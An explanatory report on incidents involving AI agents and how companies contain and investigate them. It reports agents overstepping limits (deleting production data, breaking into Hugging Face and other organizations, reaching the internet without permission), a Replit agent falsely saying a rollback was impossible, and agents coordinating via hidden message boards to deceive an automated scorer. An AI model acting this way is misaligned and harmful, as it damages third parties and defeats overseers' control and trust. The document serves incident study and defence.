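It is also less clear who the second person is when an agent makes a change. If an engineer asks an agent for a change and then approves it herself, only one person is involved. If the agent uses her credentials, the company's systems may not record that an agent made the change.

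### Amazon's Kiro outage

Something like this may have happened at Amazon in December 2025. Reuters summarized a Financial Times report that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers of Amazon's cloud business what they are spending, was interrupted for 13 hours. Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*, also retelling the Financial Times, adds that Kiro had inherited an engineer's overly broad permissions, so the deletion didn't trigger the usual approval by several people. This account is secondhand, but it fits what Amazon has confirmed about the permissions.

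Amazon called the outage "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorization before every action by default. In its statement, Amazon did not say whether the engineer had changed that default or why Kiro deleted anything. The company also called the claim of a second AWS outage entirely false, although The Decoder reports that Amazon said a second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service".

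The role allowed the agent to delete the environment, and the agent chose to do it, so "user error, not AI" leaves out part of the cause. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but that doesn't show that a competent engineer would have. Amazon told reporters that it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it didn't publish figures.

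Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production. This at least partly restores review by a second person. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer. It also matters whether the peer approves each action or only the access, because an agent can take hundreds of actions once it has access.

A second dispute followed in March 2026, over outages on Amazon's shopping site. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times had seen two versions of a document for an internal meeting, and the later one no longer included a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) covered reports that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior colleague to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing such a requirement and said that only one of the incidents involved an AI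 tool and none involved AI-written code.

NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems* cites another internal document, which announced "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 of the most important retail systems. This is compatible with Amazon's denial if the extra checks apply to every change to those systems, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Such a rule would also be easier to enforce than one for AI-assisted changes, since reviewers can't reliably tell which changes are AI-assisted.

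In the one incident that Amazon linked to an AI tool, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The tool itself changed nothing. Having a person make the changes doesn't help much if that person can't independently check what the agent recommends.

### Google's scheme

*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how Google was letting agents respond to outages as of June 2026. The design separates duties between two programs. An agent called AI Operator investigates an alert and chooses a repair, but it can't carry the repair out. It has to send a request to a separate control layer, which checks the request and then runs the tool.

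Each agent has its own identity, distinct from any person's, so records show which agent acted and systems can block agents from actions reserved for people. Agents have no standing access to production. They get only the permissions a task requires, and only when they need them. An agent set up this way could not have inherited an engineer's overly broad role, as Kiro reportedly did.

Every tool an agent can use must offer a dry run, which predicts what an action would do without doing it. Rate limits cap how often an agent can act, and circuit breakers stop it automatically if it gets stuck in a loop or uses too many resources. Rate limits help most when harm builds up one action at a time. An agent that TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* identifies as Claude Code deleted 48,000 files, and a limit of ten files a minute would have held it to about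 twenty in the same time. The limit has to count files rather than commands, because one command can delete a whole folder. A rate limit would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its database in a single call.

The control layer also assesses the risk of each request under current conditions, such as other incidents, releases in progress, the remaining error budget and the time of day. The agent's level of autonomy then determines whether a person must approve the action.

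| Level | Monitors | Investigates | Approves | Carries out | Plans several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Software | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Software | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial | Software | Software | Person | Software | Person |
| L3, high | Software | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4, full | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

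AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. If an agent requests an action at L3 but the control layer detects increased risk or an abnormal state in production, the control layer downgrades the request to L2 and sends it to an engineer for approval. Engineers can also use a "Red Button" to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw L3 permissions everywhere at once.

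An agent starts at L2 and moves up only for narrow, well-defined tasks, after it has matched what human experts did in past incidents. The match has to be exact, so "roll back" counts only if the agent names the right program and version. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require "statistically significant" success but don't publish a threshold. To be 95 percent confident that an agent chooses a harmful action less than once in 1,000 incidents, a team would have to test it on about 3,000 incidents without seeing a harmful choice, and few companies have that many incidents.

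*AI in SRE*, a shorter account of the same program by Malesevic and Heiser, adds that an agent isn't needed for work that ordinary automation already does well. It also requires a backup, automated or manual, for when an agent fails.

### Draining a server cell

Draining a cell, one of Google's examples, means telling the load balancer to stop sending requests to that group of servers. A hypothetical service runs in five cells that can each handle 1,000 requests a second. At 3 a.m. it receives 3,600 requests a second, or 720 per cell, and one cell starts returning errors.

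AI Operator finds that only the failing cell has a new program version and requests a drain. The control layer confirms that the agent may use this tool, that the request relates to an open incident, and that nobody else is changing the same service. The dry run predicts that the other four cells will each receive 900 requests a second. That is within their capacity, so the control layer runs the drain at L3 and checks that it worked. AI Operator then waits to see whether the alert clears. If it doesn't, the agent investigates again.

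At 9 a.m., with 3,900 requests a second, the same drain would leave the other cells handling 975 each. If the team counts anything above 95 percent of capacity as a raised risk, the control layer downgrades the request and an engineer has to approve it. Traffic may grow in the ten minutes she might take to respond, so the control layer should repeat the dry run after she approves. At noon, with 4,400 requests a second, the remaining cells would have to handle 1,100 each. The control layer should refuse, because the drain would overload healthy servers and spread the outage.

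The check for simultaneous actions also matters because two agents could each propose draining a different cell at 3 a.m. Each dry run would predict a safe load of 900 requests a second for each remaining cell, but the two drains together would leave three cells with 1,200 each.

None of these checks would catch a wrong diagnosis. If the agent drained a healthy cell, the checks would pass because an incident was open and there was enough capacity, but the faulty cell would keep returning errors. The control layer limits the damage a mistaken action can do, which is easier than making sure the agent is right.

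### Faster repairs are not evidence of safety

Google reports that showing engineers an AI-generated hypothesis about the cause of an incident cut the average time to mitigate it by 10 percent in an A/B test. Dashboards that gather the relevant evidence cut that time by about 44 percent in the incidents they support. Both figures are Google's own, and they measure help given to engineers, not actions taken by an agent. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that AI Operator has run in thousands of incidents, but they don't report how often it chose a harmful action, how many requests the control layer downgraded, or whether anyone has pressed the Red Button. Average time to mitigate can also hide the main danger, which is a rare but severe failure. If an agent saves five minutes in each of 999 incidents and causes a three-day outage in the next, the average still falls.

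Independent tests suggest that agents are much better at diagnosis than at repair. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of three simulated online services and introduced about sixty faults in an hour, many of them overlapping. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, mostly for grouping alerts and locating faults. The method that repaired the most faults while they were active, a set of fixed rules with no language model, repaired 2.4 percent of them.

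Some agents also made things worse. Compared with a run in which nobody intervened, one method increased the disruption to users by about half on Kimi K2.5, but slightly reduced it on GPT-5.6 Luna. Forbidding certain operations doesn't stop an agent from using permitted ones on the wrong service. No agent attempted a forbidden operation, such as reading protected secrets, but 35 percent of one standard agent's interventions on GPT-5.6 Luna were on services that the incident hadn't affected.

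The test was deliberately harsh. Each fault lasted only 4 to 12 minutes, and the agents got one turn every two minutes. In an easier benchmark with one fault at a time, agents have resolved up to 78.5 percent of the faults. Neither result applies directly to Google's agents, but both are reasons to ask a vendor for repair rates as well as diagnosis rates.

### Which actions can be undone

A team can decide how much freedom to give an agent largely by considering how hard each action is to undo. Draining a cell by mistake, for example, usually does little harm because the cell can go back into service within minutes.

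| Action | What undoing it takes | What may stay changed |
|---|---|---|
| Drain a cell | Send traffic back | Requests that failed in the meantime |
| Change a setting or release code | Restore the old version | Data written under the new version |
| Delete data | A copy that the agent couldn't delete | Anything newer than the copy |
| Pay somebody | The recipient or a bank returns the money | The loss, if they don't |
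| Send a message | Nothing can; the sender can only correct it | What the reader learned or did |

A team can roll back a change when it still has the old version and controls the system being restored. A deletion destroys the old version, and a payment puts the money under somebody else's control. An email changes what a person believes, and no command can reverse that. In these cases, the team can only take a second action that partly makes up for the first, such as asking for the money back.

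The same command can belong in different rows. Deleting a test database that a script rebuilds every night is trivial, but deleting the production database may be irreversible. So the tool has to classify the action by its target. The agent's description isn't enough, because an agent that has confused the two databases will describe the deletion as harmless.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an app with Replit's software-building agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, and had repeatedly told the agent so. The agent still deleted his production database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. An engineer should therefore test a recovery procedure instead of asking the agent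 that caused the problem whether one exists.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed publicly that the agent had deleted the data and called this unacceptable. He said the company was starting to separate development databases from production ones automatically, and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan but not act. Both changes limit what the agent can do, whereas the freeze had been only an instruction in the conversation.

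A more recent case is much less certain. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing anonymous sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to a server and that the agent had deleted a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* repeats this but notes that nobody has reported what the agent was doing on the server. The backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so editors can re-edit the season, and Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* says the release has been delayed from 22 November 2026 to some time in 2027.

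The broadcaster, TV4, changed its account during the day. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that TV4 first said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its program director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that this was not a case of an agent "acting independently", which did not rule out an agent following someone's instructions. Finally, TV4 announced that its investigation had found "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* quotes Lindqvist as saying of the AI story, "It is not true." Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

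TV4 hasn't published its investigation, and Aftonbladet's sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether an agent was responsible. Until somebody produces a log, the case shouldn't count as an agent incident. Either way, the most useful fix is to keep a backup that nobody with access to the editing server can delete, and to test that it can be restored.

Some irreversible actions can be made reversible by delaying them. Railway did this when it extended its 48-hour delay to deletions through its API. The shop could hold each refund for an hour and run its state check before sending it, or keep outgoing emails in a queue for ten minutes. Customers would wait slightly longer, and urgent messages would need an exception.

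### Approving 400 actions a day

Companies often respond to an agent's mistake by having a person approve everything it does. Suppose the shop's agents take 400 actions a day. At 30 seconds each, approving them takes three hours and 20 minutes. In 30 seconds, a person can read a command but can rarely find out what is on the volume it would delete. At two minutes each, the approvals take more than 13 hours, so the shop would need two people.

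People also get worse at this work the more of it they do, which engineers call approval fatigue. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that reviewing every line leads to rubber-stamping when AI produces much more code, though they give no data. The best evidence comes from other fields. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of earlier research, found that doctors overrode 49 to 96 percent of safety alerts in prescribing software. Overriding them was often right because many were irrelevant, but a doctor who has dismissed fifty irrelevant alerts is likely to pay little attention to the next one.

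Rare errors are also harder to spot. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a target among other objects, as a baggage screener does. Participants missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did. Checking an agent's commands is a different task, so the figures may not carry over. If they did, and 4 of the shop's 400 daily actions were wrong, the approver would miss about eight wrong actions a week.

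There is less evidence about agents themselves. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93 percent of permission prompts. A prompt therefore seldom changes what happens, and people who notice this are tempted to turn the prompts off. The approval rate alone doesn't demonstrate fatigue, because most of the requests may have been fine.

The shop can use its approver's time better by sorting the actions first. Suppose 340 of the 400 are easy to reverse, 45 can wait an hour, and 15 are neither. The agents can carry out the 340 within rate limits, and automatic checks can run on the 45 during the delay. That leaves the approver with 15 decisions. At five minutes each, they take 75 minutes, and she has time to look up the order or open the volume. The shop should also occasionally include a request she ought to refuse, with the tool disconnected,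 to measure how many she catches.

An engineer at Google who gets a downgraded request is in a similar position, since the control layer requires approval only when something looks unusual. This works as long as downgrades stay rare. If the risk threshold is so low that half of all requests need approval, the engineer again has to work through a queue of approvals.

### When rollback itself becomes risky

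Even reversible actions get harder to roll back as agents write more code. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that engineering organizations are aiming for up to four times as many changes. By the time a team finds a bad change, dozens of later ones may have gone live, and returning to the last good version removes all of them, including bug fixes and security patches. They call this the Intervening Pull Request Problem (a pull request is a proposed change to shared code).

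Suppose a company releases 100 changes a day, evenly spread, and takes six hours to notice a fault. Rolling back to the version before the fault also removes about 25 later changes. If 2 percent of changes are repairs that the company can't safely do without, the rollback has a 40 percent chance of removing at least one (1 − 0.98²⁵). With 400 changes a day, it removes about 100 later changes, and the chance rises to 87 percent. The old version may also be unable to read data that newer versions have saved in a different format.

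An engineer can often undo only the bad change, but later changes may depend on it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues prefer to put new code behind feature flags, switches like the ones Flickr used, so that an engineer can turn off the faulty part and leave the rest running. This works well if somebody put the faulty part behind a flag and tested the system with that flag off. Ten independent flags allow 1,024 combinations, more than a team is likely to test.

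Their other remedy is "fix-forward", in which an AI system quickly writes and releases a patch instead of rolling back. This avoids removing good changes but adds another AI-written change during an outage, with little time to review it. Agents' low repair rates in SRE-Marathon are a reason for caution, as is Anthropic's experience in August 2025, when a repair exposed a deeper fault. A patch is suitable once the team understands the fault. Until then, turning off the feature is safer.

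Papapanagiotou and colleagues also expect waiting periods during releases to become a bottleneck, and want automatic checks that evaluate a new version "at machine speed". Faster analysis will help with faults that produce errors immediately. But the Claude Code bug that cleared the model's reasoning appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so no check of live traffic could have found it in less than an hour. A company that can't notice a fault sooner can still reduce the number of changes that accumulate after it by releasing fewer changes at once to its most important systems.

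## Stopping, investigating and reporting

In the shop's checkout outage, the on-call engineer declared an incident because more than 5 percent of checkouts were failing. An agent can stray from its assigned task without changing any metric like that. It might read files it doesn't need, or leave notes where other agents will find them, and do no harm for weeks. Staff then have to decide whether the behavior is an incident or merely odd, and whether to stop a run that has already used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

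### When odd behavior becomes an incident

Many companies rank incidents by damage, such as the number of customers who lost service. This works poorly for an agent that has got past a limit but hasn't yet done anything further. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA proposed a different test in their voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that such an event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer.

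The agencies' definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker directed, so an agent obeying a malicious email, as in EchoLeak, is a conventional security problem. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies also define a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

People will disagree about which actions are "significant", especially at three in the morning, so a team needs its own rules. The shop might use these:

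| Level | Example | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked attempt | The agent requests a refund on another customer's order, and the tool refuses | Nobody stops the agent; the team reviews such attempts weekly |
| Harm within the agent's permissions | The agent refunds the wrong customers | The on-call engineer switches off the refund tool |
| Crossed boundary | The agent uses a credential that nobody gave it, or reaches a system outside its task | The on-call engineer stops every run at once; the head of engineering approves the restart |

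The third level applies even if no damage occurs. An agent that finds a stray password and uses it only to read a harmless file has still crossed a boundary. Many blocked attempts in one run should also raise the run by a level, because the agent may be searching for a way around the limit.

It should be easier to stop an agent than to restart it. Stopping one by mistake usually wastes only some time and money, so any on-call engineer should be able to do it without asking permission. The agencies recommend that a run start or resume only when senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says they also want shutdown policies for monitors that fail or are tampered with, as well as for misbehaving agents. This is sensible because a misbehaving agent can look well behaved when its monitor is broken.

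Even a weak suspicion can justify stopping an evaluation. Suppose stopping wastes $20,000 and missing a real breach costs $5 million. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of a breach is above 0.4 percent (20,000 / 5,000,000). But an engineer who stops a run will certainly be asked about the $20,000, and nobody will see the breach she may have prevented. A written rule for when to stop takes that pressure off her.

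### The signals at OpenAI

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had given OpenAI several warnings. The table follows the dates in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff could see | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | It reports no response |
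| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network; responders traced this to a hacking evaluation and found a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | A shared server failed under the agents' traffic; responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Took the server offline, rebuilt it and closed the known weaknesses |
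| 7 July | – | Resumed the evaluations |
| 11–13 July | No reported alert while agents broke into Hugging Face | – |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual account activity; then stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Stopped the evaluation and told Hugging Face |
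| 25 July | – | Stopped all training and inference (running the model) for the main model involved |

The warnings look clearer when read in order than they did at the time. The agents' task in the evaluation, ExploitGym, is to exploit weaknesses in software, so an alert about hacking may have looked like a sign that the test was working. OpenAI doesn't give the on-call staff's reasons for their advice, but another competent engineer might well have said the same.

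By 5 July responders had found stronger evidence, including an unauthorized account and other signs that someone controlled the server. They took the server offline that day and preserved its storage as evidence, but they treated the problem mainly as a weakness in the server. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the message board or why communication between agents mattered. The rebuilt server came online early on 6 July. Agents reached the internet again within two days and soon started a new message board.

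The response on 19 July was faster, but still slow compared with the agents. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began to stop the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They also took control of a machine underneath the server.

Turning off the model took longer still. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that every workload using this family of models was shut down. On 25 July, it stopped all remaining training and inference related to the main model and the models derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version from the same family. A team can stop an agent completely only if it has a list of every running copy, and it's better to make that list before an incident.

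### What ordinary practice could have changed

Severity rules would probably have made the biggest difference. A rule to stop any run with unauthorized internet access could have applied in May. With a rule against agents coordinating across separate runs, the on-call staff on 27 June would not have had to judge whether this hacking was normal for a hacking test. They would have needed to know only where the agents were and whom they were contacting, which they already knew.

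A near-miss review in late May would have recorded that agents could reach the internet and leave messages for each other. The responders in June and July could then have recognized both as part of a pattern. The review might also have led OpenAI to remove the agents' shared credential for the server six weeks earlier. Removing it wouldn't have been enough on its own, because the agents found another way to leave messages after OpenAI did so in July.

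**One person with authority over both security and research** would have helped connect the warnings. One team had seen the message board in May and responders had found it in June, but in July the people leading the response still didn't appreciate its significance. Security staff know how to repair a compromised server, while researchers are more likely to ask why the agents attacked it and whether the same model will do it again. That person could have refused to resume the evaluations until both questions had an answer.

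Other standard practices would have helped much less. Rebuilding a server returns it to a known good state but doesn't change the model. OpenAI reports that the agents behind the new message board had trained during the period when a message board and unauthorized internet access were available, so they probably brought the habit with them. Fixing the known weakness didn't help for long either, because the agents exploited another that nobody had known about.

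Faster human response also has limits. On 11 July, 29 minutes passed between an agent uploading a malicious file to Hugging Face and stolen credentials appearing on the message board. An engineer who got an alert and read the trace would probably not have stopped that step in time. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a workshop where participants warned that agents may fail faster than responders can react. The best chances to intervene at OpenAI came days or weeks earlier, when the agents had crossed a boundary but had not yet attacked another company.

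### Can anyone check OpenAI's plan?

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, with a plan to prevent a repeat. Outsiders should be able to tell when each item in a public plan is done, though the plan needn't name the employee responsible for it.

| Item in the plan | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Deny internet access to high-risk runs, with two separate layers of network controls | Yes, by having testers try to get out |
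| Run untrusted code in isolated virtual machines | Yes, with the same kind of test |
| Test the research systems' security regularly, using OpenAI's own models | Not yet; OpenAI gives no schedule and doesn't define full coverage |
| Add monitors and tripwires across the research systems | Partly; a staged attack would show whether they raise an alert |
| Build a tool that stops runs by workload, agent or task | Yes, once it exists, by timing a drill |
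| Monitor agents' reasoning and notify staff within 30 minutes | Yes, from the alert logs |
| Train models to be more honest and to stay within bounds | Only if OpenAI publishes its tests, thresholds and results |
| Set up a response protocol for misaligned behavior | Not yet; OpenAI was still writing it |

The monitoring item is the most precise. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is detected. It expects staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes of a page that the alert is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June staff needed a reason to stop. An auditor could check when someone responded to each severe alert from the past three months and what they decided.

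The two half-hours could add up to an hour, about twice as long as the agents needed on 11 July. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page. For a severe alert on an experimental model, pausing first and paging someone afterwards might be better.

The first of the plan's four incident response items is a set of severity-based triggers for escalation. OpenAI's examples include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents, which would have covered the May and June warnings. But the framework was still in development, and OpenAI had not specified the severity levels or the response to each. Once the rules are finished, an outsider could check them by applying them to old alerts and seeing which would lead to a stop.

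Another item is a protocol for passing on reports from monitors and employees. This would address the failure in May, when a team noticed the behavior but leaders didn't act on it. OpenAI could test the protocol by having a researcher report a staged anomaly and measuring how long the report takes to reach someone who can stop the run.

OpenAI also promises to specify which teams take part in a response and who may make important decisions, such as pausing activity, notifying affected parties and approving a restart. An outsider could easily verify both if OpenAI published a table naming one role for each decision. Without such a table, the promise to "clarify decision rights" is almost as vague as telling people to communicate better. OpenAI lists these items under "Changes made", although most describe changes it had yet to make.

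Internal bodies already review the work. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group made up of its own safety leaders, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight that OpenAI calls independent. These bodies may be able to check much more than an outsider can, but the public can't see what they conclude.

### The METR and Redwood inquiry

OpenAI also let three outside researchers examine how its agents had behaved. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on its premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

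OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the evaluation itself had contributed. OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The on-call decision of 27 June fell within those dates, but the scope excluded OpenAI's planned repairs and the effectiveness of its safeguards and investigation. As a result, nobody from outside examined why the evaluation kept running.

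The day before the agreement, METR published its own account of what a good investigation needs, which The Decoder summarizes in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

| What METR wants for investigators | What the researchers had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only; OpenAI had locked away the main model, even from its own researchers |
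| Full transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI selected; no direct access to its systems |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; the origin of the behavior in training was out of scope |
| A judgment on the planned repairs | Out of scope |

Locking away the model was a reasonable way to contain it, but it also prevented the replays that could have tested explanations of its behavior. A developer could avoid this conflict by keeping a copy for investigators on an isolated machine, if it trusts the isolation.

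OpenAI also chose the data. It first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out the gaps, it invited them back and added an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, selected because the agents had interacted with the message board. The researchers say the additional data greatly strengthened their findings. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying it, but the researchers had no power to demand it.

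OpenAI could redact non-public information from the published report. The researchers' private version contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the researchers paraphrased others. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. This safeguard is useful because readers at least know whether the researchers think a redaction matters.

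Investigators who take no payment can still face other pressures. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting researchers in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Few investigators are this open about their incentives, but the pressure will remain as long as companies can choose whether to let investigators in.

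Despite these limits, the inquiry changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI's report describes agents trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already generate the required answers within hours of setting up the message board, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make the answers look legitimate. The two explanations suggest different fixes, because hiding the answers would help against theft but do little about agents trying to deceive a scorer.

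Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report also omits the specific prompt its researchers gave the agents. She found the report less technical than the postmortem Hugging Face had published four weeks earlier, which included code and evidence from its own systems.

### Who should investigate?

A company's own staff can start at once. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. An outside team would have had to sign confidentiality agreements first. METR itself thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower early one to establish basic facts.

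Employees also have records that outsiders seldom see. OpenAI searched millions of past runs and found that probing of its infrastructure had increased during one of the training runs behind the main model. It also found cases where training had rewarded the model for getting around its restrictions. The outside inquiry couldn't have discovered this, because training was outside its scope. Some confidentiality is justified, because publishing an unfixed weakness in software that other companies use would help attackers, and transcripts may contain stolen passwords or customers' data.

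In an internal review, the company decides which questions to ask, and it has little reason to look hard at a decision that would embarrass its managers or delay a product. To its credit, OpenAI published the advice of 27 June. But it didn't explain why staff gave that advice, and nobody outside the company had the right to demand an explanation.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, want a federal body that can investigate AI incidents. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States. The board can issue subpoenas, and airlines must preserve wreckage and records. Arnold and Llerena would allow investigations only when clear triggers are met and would protect some confidential information by law.

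The comparison with air accident investigation works well for investigators' powers, but less well for what triggers an investigation and how quickly it must finish. An airliner crash is obvious, but OpenAI didn't know for a week that its agents had broken into another company. Major air accident investigations often take a year or more, which is acceptable for an aircraft type that will fly for decades, but a developer may have replaced a model several times by then. AI investigators do have the advantage that they can rerun a model many times to test a theory, if the developer preserves it, whereas air investigators can't repeat a crash.

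Senator Ed Markey has introduced a bill to create a federal board that would investigate hacks by AI agents. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* describes a board of five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with the power to subpoena witnesses. It would review only hacks that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure, so it would miss many lessons from less harmful incidents. The Hugging Face break-in might not qualify, since Hugging Face is a private company.

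The strongest arrangement would combine internal and outside review. Employees would stop the agents and preserve the evidence. Within days, outside investigators would get a copy of the evidence and choose their own sample and questions. The developer could ask them to withhold a dangerous technical detail, but not a finding about its own decisions. Most companies couldn't do this for every wrong refund, so it would make sense only for boundary crossings and other severe incidents.

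### Anthropic's evaluations

Anthropic had similar incidents at about the same time. On 30 July, it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, in incidents dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

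Misconfigured tests can be hard to classify under the agencies' definition of a control incident. If an operator tells an agent to attack a practice server but supplies an address that belongs to a real company, the agent has done what it was told, and the fix is to check the address. If a gap in the network instead lets the agent leave the practice server and look for other targets, it has taken an uninstructed action. National Law Review reports that the agencies' examples include exploiting a weakness introduced by human error. A reviewer needs the instructions and the trace to tell these cases apart, because "misconfigured evaluation" could describe both.

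An October disclosure was clearer. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic had asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. In May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. Nobody seems to have noticed the May applications in time to prevent the August ones, though Hoefer doesn't say when Anthropic discovered them.

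In July another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. The police criticized the delay, most of which came before Anthropic knew about the tip. A law that requires notice within three days of discovery wouldn't have shortened the delay much.

### The Medicare portal

In Australia, much of the delay in notifying the government came after the developer knew of the breach. An OpenAI agent had gained access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, report that OpenAI sent the notice by email to a general public inbox. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, counts 84 days between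 the breach and the notice, which puts the breach at about 18 June.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October |
| Medicare portal | About 18 June | August | 10 September |

OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation. A developer can notify the affected organization before finding the cause, but the notice has to state which system the agent reached, when, what it may have seen, and whom to call. The organization can then check its own logs before they expire. It may also know things that the developer doesn't, as Hugging Face did.

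The delay also reflects badly on the August plan in which OpenAI promised to clarify who decides when to notify affected parties. OpenAI published the plan about two weeks before it told Australia. If it waited a month to tell Australia, as Fischer and Presta report, it already knew about the portal when it published the plan.

Fischer and Presta write that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google disclosed this publicly nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. When a test involves two companies, their contract should specify which one notifies the victims, because otherwise each may wait for the other.

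### What the law requires

According to Fischer and Presta, no US federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its agent has escaped or broken into another system. In October, a White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a senior defense official in charge of designing a process. The clearest legal duties come from individual US states and the European Union.

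| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | A "serious incident" involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice | In use; voluntary | The same, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm; 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
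| California, SB 53 | In force | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts at the beginning of 2027 | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Starts at the beginning of 2027 | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours |

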